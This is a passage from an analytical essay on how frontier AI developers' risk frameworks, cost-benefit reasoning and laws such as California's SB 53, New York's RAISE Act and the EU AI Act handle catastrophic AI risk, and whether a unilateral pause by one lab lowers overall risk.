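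METR published a second review alongside the first, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This suggests that Anthropic accepted at least part of the criticism, though the evidence is METR's account rather than a reply from Anthropic.

Even a well-supported "very low" would not be enough to set a budget, because readers who accept the phrase can still disagree about the probability it stands for. Removing the risk of a $500 billion disaster is worth $500,000 if "very low" means one in a million, and $500 million if it means one in a thousand.

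OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. However, the tiers in its framework for regulators describe what a model can do and give no probabilities. OpenAI has also published a useful cost figure, the 20% overhead in computing power that monitoring adds. Suppose the monitored work costs $1 billion and monitoring adds $200 million. Against a $500 billion disaster, monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the probability by at least 0.04 percentage points. OpenAI may have good reason to think it does, but outsiders can't check this from the overhead figure.

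Outsiders therefore can't apply a cost-benefit limit to these companies using their published figures. The companies may have better figures internally, but the weakness METR found was in evidence that Anthropic had chosen to present, and the reviewers also had access to some private material. A developer that cited a cost-benefit limit to reject a measure against catastrophe would have to supply a calculation that neither company has published.

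### What the law requires

GovAI writes that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a published framework more readily than any particular level of safety.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The statute sets no maximum risk and contains no cost-benefit test. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The highest estimate given earlier for the cost of a two-week delay was $500 million, so a company that considered only the penalty would release the model and pay, and would also have an incentive to promise little in its framework.

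OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal commitments apart from their most ambitious ones. OpenAI addresses SB 53 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic does so in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a court would have had to consider the cost of reducing it and the model's benefits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

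The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino called this unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and allowed costs and benefits to be weighed. They used negligence law and the rules for medical devices to explain what a reasonable judgement would involve. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say, because decisions about acceptable risk depend partly on values.

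The final Act adopted only part of this. Article 9 requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be one they judge acceptable. Reasonableness remains in the article's scope, which covers only risks that design, development or information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. A developer could argue from that word that an extremely expensive fix is outside its duty, but it can't rely on a cost-benefit calculation alone.

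Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't govern frontier models as such. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no point at which they may stop. Article 56 calls for the measures in the code of practice to be proportionate to the risks, which means that graver risks call for stronger measures, not that each measure has to be worth its cost. A $10 million measure may be small relative to a $100 billion risk and still reduce expected losses by only $1 million.

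Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign it define in advance what risk they will accept, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. The criteria limit risk, but the developer proposes the level of the limit. OpenAI's framework for regulators follows this pattern closely.

Only negligence law explicitly weighs cost, through the comparison behind the Hand formula. American courts also treat rivals' conduct differently than the companies' frameworks do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owners liable because a whole trade may lag in adopting a precaution. A developer that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had none could cite that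 competitor as evidence of industry practice, but that evidence would not settle the case.

### Whether stopping alone makes the world safer

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development. It also argues that the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

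A pause by a careful company can raise the overall risk if it lets a careless rival take the lead. Suppose that only the first company to build a certain model affects the risk, and that the chance of catastrophe is 4% if a careful company builds it and 12% if a careless rival does. A pause would let the careful company cut its 4% to 2%, but the rival might build the model first. The pause lowers the overall risk if the chance of that happening is below 20%. A company three months ahead could probably pause for one month and stay below that threshold, but not for six.

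If instead each company's models are dangerous in their own right, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest, a developer has less to fear from pausing alone. If three developers each carry a 1% risk, a pause by one removes about a third of the total. To cancel that reduction, the rivals' combined risk would have to rise by the same amount, for instance because they used their new revenue to race faster. This may happen, but the developer has to show that it would.

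Critics can also question who decides which company is the careful one. In the first example, suppose the company has underestimated its risk, and the true figure is 8%, which a pause would still halve. The pause is then worthwhile unless the chance of losing the lead exceeds 50%. A company that is overconfident in its own safety will therefore see pausing as worse than it is. This concern deserves to be taken seriously because METR's review found a company's reasoning about its own models inadequate even where the conclusion was correct.

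The second part of the defence is weaker for short pauses. When OpenAI halted much of its research computing in the summer of 2026, it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so that it could resume before the rest. Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying its safety researchers through a delay of some months. The argument is stronger for a pause of several years, because the company would probably lose its revenue and its access to the strongest models.

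Competition doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. OpenAI had already paused some of its training by September, when Wang and Soni reported that some analysts thought no leading lab would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage. Anthropic later delayed its next model. However, a six-week delay is weak evidence that a company would accept a much longer one.

A voluntary pause also lacks the effect on rivals that a credible commitment can have in the race models, because rivals can't rely on a firm that merely reserves the right to pause. Anthropic's old pledge looked like such a commitment, but the company withdrew it before careless rivals had tested it, which will make any later pledge by a developer harder to believe. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.
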